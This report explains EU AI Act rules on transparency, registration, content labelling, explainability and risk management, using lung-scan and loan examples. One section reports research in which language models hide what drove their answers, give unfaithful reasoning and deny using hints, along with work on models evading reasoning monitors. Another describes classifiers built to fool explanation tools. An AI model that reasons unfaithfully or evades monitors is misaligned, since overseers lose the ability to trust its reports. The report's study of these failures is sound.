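| (e) | Computing resources, expected lifetime and maintenance | Required hardware, five years, quarterly updates |
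| (f) | Where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret logs | A monthly export with a guide to each field |

Providers must report performance by group only "when appropriate", and they are the first to judge when it is. This is a weak point, because results can be poor for some patients even when the overall figure is good.

The Act's definition of intended purpose, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers sales materials and technical documentation as well as the instructions, so a provider can't state a system's limits only in the instructions and promise more elsewhere. Suppose a provider instructs radiologists to read every scan but claims in a brochure that they can skip the unflagged ones. An authority could treat the brochure as part of the intended purpose and ask for evidence that skipping is safe.

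A short extract from the instructions might read as follows.

> **Purpose.** This software flags chest scans of adults that may show lung cancer, so that a radiologist can examine them closely. It does not diagnose cancer, and a scan it does not flag may still show a tumour.
>
> **Performance.** If your patients resemble those in our tests, 100,000 scans should produce the results below. Overall sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 95%.

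| Age | Scans | Cancers | Cancers flagged | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 55 | 30,000 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 897 |
| 55 to 74 | 50,000 | 500 | 470 | 30 | 2,485 |
| 75 and over | 20,000 | 400 | 340 | 60 | 1,568 |
| All | 100,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 4,950 |

> **Known failures.** The software often misses tumours smaller than 6 mm and tumours close to the heart. Scars from tuberculosis cause extra false alarms. We have not tested it on children or on scanners that are not on the attached list. **Oversight.** A radiologist must read every scan, flagged or not. To reject a flag, press "Dismiss" and choose a reason. Each month, check what share of scans the software flagged. If it is below 4.5% or above 7.5%, switch the software off under "Settings" and call us.

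In the age breakdown, patients aged 75 and over account for a fifth of the scans but 60 of the 100 missed cancers. Sensitivity in that group is 85%, compared with 94% for patients aged 55 to 74. A geriatric hospital that saw only the overall figures would expect better results than it would get.

To help providers write such documents, AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has published a guide that follows Article 13 section by section. There is also a European standard on transparency, prEN 18229-2, which is still a draft, like the logging standard. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as a set of terms, concepts, requirements and guidance for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market.

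### Notice to the people affected

Article 13 gives a patient or job applicant no right to see the instructions. However, Article 26(11), quoted by the law firm activeMind.legal, requires deployers to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system if the system has a use listed in Annex III and makes or helps make decisions about them. According to the recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, another law firm, this notice should include the system's purpose, the type of decisions it makes and the person's right to an explanation. Article 26(11) doesn't specify how or when deployers must give the notice.

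Under this provision, a company that uses AI to sort job applications must tell the applicants, but a hospital that uses the scan software does not have to tell its patients. The scan software is also high-risk, but as a medical device, and the provision covers only uses listed in Annex III. Patients may still learn of the software through national medical law or the hospital's own policy.

An employer must give affected workers and their representatives a separate notice before using a high-risk system at the workplace, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. RTR, the Austrian regulator that advises companies on the Act, counts recruitment software among the systems covered.

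### The public database

Before selling most Annex III systems, a provider must register itself and the system in an EU database, under the provision reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 49 Registration*. Public authorities that deploy these systems must also register their use. Systems that manage critical infrastructure go into national registers, and entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section the public can't see. The database is unlikely to have many entries before the Annex III rules start in December 2027.

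The European Commission's *Annex VIII* requires a full entry to give the system's purpose, the data it uses, its basic operating logic, the countries where it is available and any certificate from a notified body. The provider also uploads the declaration of conformity and, except in policing and migration, the instructions for use. A rejected job applicant could therefore read the same instructions as the employer. The scan software is again excluded, because medical devices have their own European database, Eudamed.

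Providers that rely on the exemption in Article 6(3) make a shorter entry. Suppose a company sells a program that sorts job applications into folders by file type, and concludes that this is only a narrow procedural task. It must register its name, the program, the program's intended purpose and market status, and the condition for exemption it relies on. Until July 2026 the Act also required a summary of the company's reasons and a list of the countries where it sold the program.

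They did so to reduce paperwork for systems that pose little risk. The short entry is a compromise, because the Commission had wanted to abolish registration for exempted systems. However, the public can no longer check the company's claim, because the entry shows that the company says its program performs a narrow procedural task but not why. Only an authority can demand the full assessment. Public scrutiny would be most useful here, because a provider that wrongly exempts itself also escapes all the other high-risk requirements.

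### Chatbots and synthetic content

Article 50 is the part of the transparency rules that companies must already follow. It covers systems whether or not they are high-risk, and the European Commission dates its application from 2 August 2026. It contains these main duties:

- Providers must design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must add a machine-readable mark to the output.
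- Deployers must tell people when they expose them to emotion recognition or to biometric categorisation, which sorts people by features such as their faces.
- Deployers must disclose deepfakes, and also AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

Generators on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, a grace period that has just ended. The Commission published its final guidelines on 20 July, less than two weeks before the duties began. They exempt routine help such as correcting spelling and grammar, according to CADE Project's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements*.

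Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission and the European AI Board have accepted as adequate. The code generally calls for providers to mark outputs in several layers, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). One layer is rarely enough, because a label stored in a file's metadata disappears when someone takes a screenshot, while a watermark in the pixels may survive. For visible labels, the Commission offers a set of EU icons, which Digital Watch's *EU publishes the final Code for labelling AI-generated content* describes as optional.

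In a 2025 study of watermarking adoption, Bram Rijsbosch, Gijs van Dijck and Konrad Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators. They found that only 38% had adequate machine-readable marking and only 18% had visible deepfake labels. The duties did not yet apply, so these figures are a baseline and do not measure violations.

### What companies disclose in practice

Foundation models are large general-purpose models that other companies build products on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of these models on 100 indicators of what they tell the public. The average score was 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, and how people use the models after release and the effects of that use.

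The average score was 37 in the first index, in October 2023, and 58 six months later in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team then added indicators, made several others stricter and scored some companies for the first time. The fall to 40 therefore doesn't mean that companies withdrew a third of their information. Cooperation also varied, with seven companies submitting their own reports and the team compiling the other six.

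These gaps matter to product makers because a company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model needs facts about the model to complete its own technical documentation. The AI Act therefore requires the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing what information and technical access the suppliers will provide. Such an agreement can meet both companies' needs without telling the public anything. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) similarly criticises recent laws and voluntary commitments under which developers increasingly disclose information privately. It reviewed what 13 organisations publish about their models' effects and found uneven progress.

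Medical devices are a better guide to what product law achieves, because regulators have reviewed AI devices for years. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary for most devices it clears. Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues (2024), in *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*, read the documents for 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023:

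| Information in the public documents | Share of devices |
|---|---|
| Detailed results of performance studies | 46.1% |
| Age of the people studied | 18.4% |
| Race or ethnicity of the people studied | 3.6% |
| Link to a scientific publication on safety and efficacy | 1.9% |

A later and larger audit, *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025), scored 1,012 devices and found an average of 3.3 out of 17 points. More than half of the summaries contained no performance figure. Scores rose by only 0.88 points after the FDA and partner agencies issued guidelines on good practice in 2021, which suggests voluntary guidance had a small effect.

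European patients get even less information. EU law requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and for devices in the highest risk class, which leaves out most software for reading scans. In *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, Jana Fehr and colleagues (2024) assessed the public documentation they could find on 14 CE-marked radiology products. Transparency scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9% of the maximum, with a median of 29.1%. Information on training data and on limits to safe use was often missing.

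All three audits covered only public documents. A regulator may well have seen the patients' ages in a confidential file, so a gap in the summary doesn't prove that nobody checked. But the gap makes it hard for a hospital comparing two products to find out whether either maker tested on patients like its own. The instructions for use required by Article 13 should help the hospital once it has bought a product, but the Act won't put them in the public database for medical devices.

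### Why a complete document can fail its reader

A busy doctor could easily take the scan software's 90% sensitivity to mean that a flagged patient has a 90% chance of cancer, when the chance is about 15%. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (Gigerenzer et al., 2007) describes a test of whether 160 gynaecologists would make this mistake. The doctors learned that 1% of women screened have breast cancer, that a mammogram detects 90% of cancers, and that it gives a false alarm in 9% of healthy women. They then chose one of four answers for the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer.

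Only 21% of the doctors chose the right answer, which was about one in ten, and most chose 81% or 90%. After learning to convert the percentages into counts of women, 87% of them answered correctly. They had every number they needed both times. This is a good argument for writing instructions with counts, as in the sample above, even though Article 13 would accept percentages alone.

Counts also have a limit, because they depend on who the patients are. In a specialist clinic where 5% of patients have lung cancer, 49% of the people the same software flags would actually have the disease. The provider can't know each hospital's figure in advance, so it can only explain how to calculate it, and someone at the hospital has to do the calculation.

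The length of the instructions is another obstacle. Deployers must follow them, so the hospital can be blamed for ignoring any warning the provider includes. That gives providers a reason to list every conceivable problem, which buries the few warnings that matter most. The radiologist using the system may never see the instructions, since they probably went to the purchasing department.

A clear and complete document can also be wrong. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) divides the ways of verifying compliance into controls, which include checks on documents and procedures, and tests of how the system behaves. Confirming that the instructions state a sensitivity for patients over 75 is a control, but finding out whether that figure is true requires testing the system on scans.

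Few researchers have tested AI documentation on its intended readers. Anamaria Crisan and colleagues came close in *Interactive Model Cards* (2022). They asked 30 people, some experts and some analysts without training in machine learning, to think aloud while using a model card, a short standard description of a model. They concluded that such documents mainly suit experts, and that non-experts benefited from trying out the model alongside the text. The study gathered comments and did not score answers as right or wrong, so it can't show how often a reader would misuse a system.

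EU medicines law has a stricter check. Manufacturers normally test a leaflet on members of the public before it goes into a box of pills. The Commission's readability guideline sets a target of 90% of readers being able to find a given piece of information, and 90% of those being able to show they understand it. Article 13 requires comprehensible instructions but no such test. The maker of the scan software may still have to run one, because the main usability standard for medical devices treats the accompanying documents as part of the user interface. A company that sells hiring software has no equivalent rule.

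## Explainability: giving reasons for an output

A hospital can find out from the lung-scan software's instructions how often the software is right, but the instructions can't explain to a radiologist why it flagged a particular scan. EU law provides for explanations of individual outputs in three places, for different people and under different conditions.

### The three legal demands

Article 13 of the AI Act is meant for the professionals who work with a system. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret an output and use it appropriately. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke published, the instructions must describe features that help explain an output, but only "where applicable". The article therefore doesn't require providers to build such features, and a provider could argue that a score with a good guide to its meaning is enough.

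Article 86 serves the people about whom a deployer decides. A person can ask the deployer for an explanation under these conditions:

- The deployer took the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure.
- The decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way.
- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

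The deployer must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, says in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that it had campaigned for this right because people who don't know why they were turned down can't challenge an unfair or mistaken decision. A patient can't use Article 86 to ask about the scan software, because Annex III doesn't list it.

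The third demand comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can give their own view, contest the result and have a human intervene. Under Article 15(1)(h) they can also obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved".

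| | AI Act, Article 13 | AI Act, Article 86 | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the information | Deployers | People affected by a decision | People affected by a decision |
| Who supplies it | Provider | Deployer | Organisation responsible for the data processing |
| Human involvement | Irrelevant | A person may take the final decision | Decision must be solely automated |
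| Content | What deployers need to interpret outputs | Role of the system and main elements of the decision | Logic, significance and expected consequences |
| Start | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2026 on paper | May 2018 |

In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be a "solely automated" decision under the GDPR if a lender draws strongly on it. The GDPR's rules on such decisions can therefore still apply when a bank employee signs every refusal.

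Article 18(8) of the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026, also gives borrowers a right to a clear explanation of any credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the right. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, concludes that the directive therefore applies instead of Article 86 in credit scoring. That seems right for most refusals, although the words "to the extent" would let Article 86 fill any gap the directive leaves. Article 86 should matter more in hiring and education, where a person often makes the final decision with a system's help.

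### When people can rely on Article 86

The July 2026 amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* confirms that the general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not change. The right in Article 86 therefore already exists, at least formally.

Article 86 would be difficult to rely on before December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed. A bigger obstacle is the exemption in Article 111(2) for unchanged systems already on the market, which covers deployers as well as providers. Read literally, the exemption means that an employer that bought a hiring tool in 2025 does not have to give rejected applicants an explanation under Article 86 until someone redesigns the tool after 2 December 2027.

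An applicant could reasonably reply that Article 86 regulates decisions, not products, and that the legislators chose not to postpone it. But the wording of Article 111 is against this argument.

Two national courts asked the EU Court about Article 86 before it applied. In the first case, a Bulgarian court has to decide a dispute between the phone company Yettel and a customer (Official Journal of the European Union, *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Sofiyski rayonen sad*, 2025). According to Covington's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025), the questions include whether a court can make a company hand over its source code and algorithm. The second case concerns algorithmic expert reports. According to EU Law Radar, one question is whether an expert satisfies Article 86 by checking a system's result against professional experience.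 In May 2026, Smith wrote in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* that neither case could succeed on Article 86 yet.

### What counts as an explanation in court

The GDPR mentions a right to "an explanation of the decision reached" only in a recital, and lawyers argued for years about whether the binding articles contained such a right. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025.

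A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian woman, called CK in the court papers, a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. She complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, citing trade secrecy, and lost in 2019.

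CK still got no explanation. The company had said that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, thought this sufficient. But the score the company had disclosed to her showed a very good credit standing, which did not fit the refusal. CK challenged the city's decision in court, and a court-appointed expert listed what CK would need to check the company's account. These items included the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated under the same rule over a year.

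The EU Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result, but it did not adopt the expert's list. Even if its system is complicated, the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person understands which of their data it used and how. Sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Austrian court could, however, accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

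The Court based this on the right to contest an automated decision, which is of little use to someone who can't understand the reasons for the decision. The ruling also undermines some earlier national judgments. Górski recounts that an Amsterdam appeal court had required disclosure of only the general weights a system uses across all cases, and that an Austrian court had taken a similar view. Those weights alone would hardly explain the result in CK's case.

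The Court held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides what the person may see. Austria therefore could not keep its rule that companies may normally refuse a request if it would reveal trade secrets. The authority or court can now check a claim of secrecy, but only if the person is prepared to complain or sue, and CK's dispute over a €10 contract had lasted for years.

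Germany's highest civil court applied similar reasoning to four SCHUFA cases in October 2026. Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, had traced the cases back to three EU rulings that limited credit bureaus' data processing and strengthened access rights. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that SCHUFA must explain how it weighs each type of data. The judges also found that six appeal courts had demanded too much proof from consumers. A Dresden court must now rehear the cases, so it is still undecided exactly how much detail SCHUFA must give. SCHUFA is already replacing the model at issue, but Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only when it hurts"), warns against dismissing the rulings as outdated and thinks they set a dangerous course.

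### Interpretable models

The simplest way to explain a calculation is to use one that people can follow. In a points system for loans, for example, an applicant might need 60 points to pass but get only 30 for income and 25 for payment history. Both the applicant and a judge can see that the total is five points short. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method in credit scoring, works in much the same way, giving each item of data a weight.

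In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that developers should use interpretable models for serious decisions. She reasoned that a separate explanation of a complex model must be wrong somewhere, since an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model. Her argument is persuasive for loans, where the data are a few dozen meaningful items. It is less useful for chest scans, where the data are millions of brightness values and no short formula finds tumours well. Some interpretable models are also less accurate than complex ones.

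"Interpretable" usually means interpretable to a specialist. Górski notes that banks often choose simple models, but mainly so that their own staff can check and improve them. A customer who receives a table of regression weights may learn no more than CK did.

### Feature attribution

When a model is too complex to follow, developers use post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has computed its output. The most common type, feature attribution, assigns each feature, or item of input data, a share of the output.

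SHAP, a method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, does this with a formula from game theory. Lloyd Shapley devised the formula in 1953 to divide winnings fairly among players who had cooperated. In a model, the features are the players:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the contribution of feature i, and n is the number of features. The sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of features in S. The term v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are available. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i is added to S. The first bracket is a weight that makes φᵢ the average of these changes over every order in which the features could be added.

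Suppose a bank's model uses two features, income and payment history. For one applicant, it gives these probabilities of approval:

| What the model knows | Approval probability |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.20 |
| Income only | 0.50 |
| Payment history only | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.80 |

With two features there are only two possible orders, so each has a weight of one half.

| Order | Income adds | Payment history adds |
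|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| Payment history first | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Income contributes 0.40 and payment history 0.20, which add up to the whole rise from 0.20 to 0.80, as Shapley values always do. Income by itself adds 0.30 and payment history by itself adds 0.10. The remaining 0.20 comes from the combination of the two, and the formula splits it equally between them.

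Twenty features form more than a million sets, so software usually estimates Shapley values from a sample of those sets. Most models also can't run with a feature missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other people, and the result depends on which people the developer picks. An applicant's income may count in their favour when the comparison group is all applicants, but against them when it is people with large mortgages.

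LIME, an older alternative, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula to the results. For images, attribution methods usually produce a heat map of the areas that affected the output most.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the data that would have led to a different result. Suppose the bank lends only at a probability of 0.85 or more. It refuses the applicant in the example, who earns €2,800 a month and has a probability of 0.80. The bank runs the model again with higher incomes and the same payment history, and finds that the probability would be 0.86 at €3,100. The counterfactual explanation is that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned €300 more a month.

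The Shapley values didn't give the applicant this information. Both contributions were positive, although the bank rejected the application, and neither showed how much more income the applicant needed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) proves more generally that, for sufficiently rich models, SHAP and some similar methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting how an output will respond to a change in a feature.

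Each case usually has several counterfactuals, and the company chooses which to disclose. One fewer late payment might also have secured the loan. Some changes, such as being five years younger, are useless as advice but may be valuable evidence of discrimination. Others are unrealistic because one change can bring another. For example, a person who changes jobs to earn €300 more also loses their years of service with the old employer, which may count against them in the model.

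### Whether explanations are true to the model

An explanation can sound convincing and still misdescribe the calculation behind an output. How accurately it describes that calculation is usually called its "faithfulness". Researchers found serious problems with the faithfulness of explanations well before the AI Act passed.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested whether heat maps reflect a model's workings by replacing the trained values in image-recognition models with random ones, layer by layer. This destroyed what the models had learned, so a heat map that depended on it should have changed completely. Some methods passed, but the maps from two popular ones, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, hardly changed when the researchers randomised the upper layers. Those maps mostly traced edges in the picture and would have looked just as plausible to a user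 of a broken model.

Different methods can also give different reasons for the same output. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered such disagreements in their work. The data scientists mostly resolved these by rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method. If a bank can choose between two explanations, it has an incentive to send the one that is harder to contest.

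A company can go further and deliberately design its model to produce misleading explanations. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), by Dylan Slack and colleagues, shows how to do this by exploiting the artificial cases with which both methods query a model. The researchers built a classifier that decided by race for real people but switched to a harmless rule when it detected an artificial case. On data about criminal defendants, LIME then no longer ranked race as the most important feature, even though race decided every real case. SHAP was harder to fool but often failed too. An authority that suspects discrimination should therefore test the model on real cases instead of relying on the company's explanations.

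### Language models' written reasoning

Large language models can write out their reasoning before they answer. This text seems to explain how the model reached its answer, without a separate explanation method. An employer that uses such a model to screen job applications might be tempted to send the text to rejected applicants.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what drove its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a note that a professor favoured answer A. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning in only 25% of cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the other cases, the models typically justified the hinted answer on other grounds.

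Hints are artificial, so Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for the same problem in ordinary questions. For *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), they asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and then whether B is longer than A. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

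Written reasoning is more reliable when a model needs it to solve the problem. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that when tasks were hard enough, models had to write down the steps that mattered, where a monitor could see them. A model can reject a job application without a long calculation, so this finding offers little reassurance about the employer's letter.

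Results from 2026 are mixed. *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (Walden, 2026) repeated the hint experiment and asked the models directly about unusual content in the prompt. The models often denied using hints that had demonstrably changed their answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne et al., 2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answer to an altered version of the question. Across 18 models, explanations achieved 11% to 37% of the possible improvement in prediction, but 5% to 15% of the explanations were badly misleading.

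According to these newer figures, a model's explanation is informative on average but sometimes false, and a reader can't tell which from the explanation alone. The EU Court requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied", so the employer would need better evidence than the model's own text. The employer could, for example, rerun the application with a different age or name and see whether the answer changes.

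### Whether explanations help people catch errors

A faithful explanation should help a radiologist or loan officer notice when a system is wrong. Experiments have mostly found that it doesn't.

In medicine, one of the best tests is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues. They showed 457 American clinicians written cases and chest X-rays of patients with acute breathing failure and asked for diagnoses. Some cases came with predictions from a good AI model, and others with predictions from a deliberately biased one, which might, for example, diagnose pneumonia in anyone over 80. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps, which for the biased model could highlight areas irrelevant to the disease.

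| Help the clinicians received | Change in diagnostic accuracy, from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Good model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Good model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps should have revealed that the model was biased. They reversed only about two points of the 11-point drop the model had caused, and that difference could have been due to chance.

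In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Drew Prinster and colleagues compared two types of explanation with 220 physicians, most of them radiologists. One marked the suspicious area on the patient's X-ray, and the other showed typical examples of the disease. When the AI's advice was correct, physicians who saw the marked area were right 92.8% of the time, against 85.3% for those who saw examples. When the advice was wrong, marking the area did not help, and the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%.

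Seeing a model's whole calculation doesn't necessarily help either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 3,800 people estimate flat prices in New York. Participants who could see a simple model's two features and their weights predicted its behaviour better. However, they were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake on an unusual flat, such as one with three bathrooms and a single bedroom. The researchers suspected that the extra information had distracted participants. The difference disappeared when the researchers drew attention to the unusual feature.

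*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) found a case where explanations do help people catch an AI's mistakes. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues gave 731 people mazes to solve with an AI that was sometimes wrong. In hard mazes, people were less likely to accept a wrong route when an explanation let them check it quickly. In easy mazes, the explanation made no difference because people could check the route just as easily without it.

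An explanation seems to help when it makes an answer easier to verify. In the lung-scan example, an outline around a suspected tumour shows radiologists where to look, which could help them dismiss some of the 4,950 false alarms. It can't help with the 100 missed cancers, because a cleared scan has no outline.

### Matching methods to the legal demands

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to rank post-hoc methods by how well they meet each article's requirements. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness, stability and brevity, then weighted each property by how strongly they thought the article required it. For Article 86, SHAP scored 0.80 out of 1. The same formula gives 0.67 for DiCE, which generates counterfactuals, and 0.40 for LIME. DiCE lost the most points on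 stability, because it can produce a different counterfactual each time it runs.

The ratings are the authors' judgements. They drafted them with ChatGPT, then revised them, and did not test the methods on users. The ranking also omits the EU Court's main concern, whether a person can use the explanation to contest the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes this objection to legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, who raised it in 2017. On that measure, the counterfactual should rank higher than SHAP for most applicants.

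| Legal demand | Suitable methods | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deployers can interpret outputs (Article 13) | Interpretable models; heat maps or SHAP values for trained staff | Users may trust wrong outputs more |
| Explanation of a decision (Article 86) | An account of who decided what, with the main factors for this person and a counterfactual | No method shows how much a human decision-maker relied on the output |
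| Meaningful information about the logic (GDPR) | Interpretable models; counterfactuals with the data used and its weight | The company chooses which counterfactual to give |

Górski thinks no technical method is enough for consumers. He compares an AI system to a judge, whose written judgment sets out facts, law and argument, not what went on in the judge's brain. A bank should justify refusing a loan in the same way. This would give people something they can dispute, but a bank could write a lawful justification that has nothing to do with why its model refused the loan. The EU Court's requirement that the principles given be those actually applied guards against this. A good explanation therefore needs both a justification in ordinary language and a test that the justification matches the model.

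For the applicant in the loan example, a suitable letter might read:

> Our automated system refused your application. It used your monthly income (€2,800) and your payment history (one late payment in 2025). In your case, income had about twice as much effect on the result as payment history. If you had earned €3,100 with the same payment history, the system would have approved the loan. If any of this information is wrong, or you disagree with the decision, you can reply to this letter, and a loan officer with the power to change the decision will review your case.

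The letter contains no formula, and a customer could read it in a minute. An authority could check each claim by rerunning the model.

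## Risk control: reducing hazards to an accepted level

A hospital can learn from good instructions and explanations that the lung-scan software misses 100 cancers a year, but knowing this doesn't make the software miss fewer. Article 9 of the AI Act therefore requires the provider to reduce such risks until the remaining risk is acceptable. People disagree most about what counts as acceptable, because the Act doesn't set a level.

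### The procedure in Article 9

Providers of high-risk systems must set up a risk management system, which is a documented procedure that runs for the whole life of the product. The European Commission's *Article 9* page gives these steps:

1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose.
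2. Estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse".
3. Evaluate any further risks that appear in data from post-market monitoring.
4. Adopt "appropriate and targeted" measures against the risks.

The provider then judges the residual risk for each hazard and for the system as a whole. If either is unacceptable, it adds measures and judges again. If no measure reduces the risk enough, the provider can't lawfully sell the system. After the sale, data from hospitals or employers can restart the procedure.

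Foreseeable misuse means use outside the intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. It need not be malicious. A radiologist with a long queue who stops reading the scans the software has not flagged is misusing it in this sense.

The duty to adopt measures is better read as covering the risks of misuse as well as those of intended use. Its wording mentions only the risks identified in intended use, so on a literal reading a provider would have to evaluate the risks of misuse but could then ignore them. However, Article 9(5) requires providers to reduce risks "identified and evaluated" under the whole procedure, and there would be little point in evaluating a risk that nobody has to reduce.

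Article 9(3) limits the provider's responsibility to risks that it can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. For example, if a hospital has too few radiologists to follow up the flags, the software company can't hire more, but it can state in the instructions how many flags to expect. A provider that already has a risk management procedure under another EU law, such as a medical device maker, can combine it with the one Article 9 requires.

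### Finding the hazards

A hazard is only a possible source of harm, and something else usually has to happen before anyone is hurt. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft European standard prEN 18228, has an annex with examples of hazards and of the situations and harms they can lead to. For the scan software, a provider might start with these:

| Hazard | What else has to happen | Harm |
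|---|---|---|
| The software clears a scan that shows cancer | The radiologist trusts the result and doesn't look closely | Late diagnosis, possibly death |
| The software flags a healthy patient | A doctor orders further tests | Anxiety, radiation, complications from a biopsy |
| A hospital installs a scanner unlike those in the training data | Sensitivity falls and nobody notices | More late diagnoses |
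| The training data contain few scans of older patients | The software misses more of their cancers | Worse care for one age group |

The Act contains no list of hazards, but some of its requirements imply particular ones. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), researchers at the Technical University of Munich and Siemens, split Articles 9 to 15 into 87 separate requirements. Four raters then classified each one by whether it addressed a source of risk specific to AI, prescribed a process or called for documentation.

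| Article | Requirements | Requirements about AI-specific risk sources |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | 18 | 0 |
| 10, data | 19 | 11 |
| 11, technical documentation | 6 | 0 |
| 12, logs | 8 | 0 |
| 13, information for deployers | 16 | 2 |
| 14, human oversight | 12 | 8 |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 8 | 6 |
| Total | 87 | 27 |

All 18 requirements in Article 9 concern process. The researchers conclude that legislators deliberately left it to providers to identify the risks. The researchers derived 40 risk sources from the other articles, of which 17 concern data, 13 concern the interaction between people and AI, and 10 are technical. These include inaccurate labels, automation bias, the lack of a way to stop the system, and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data.

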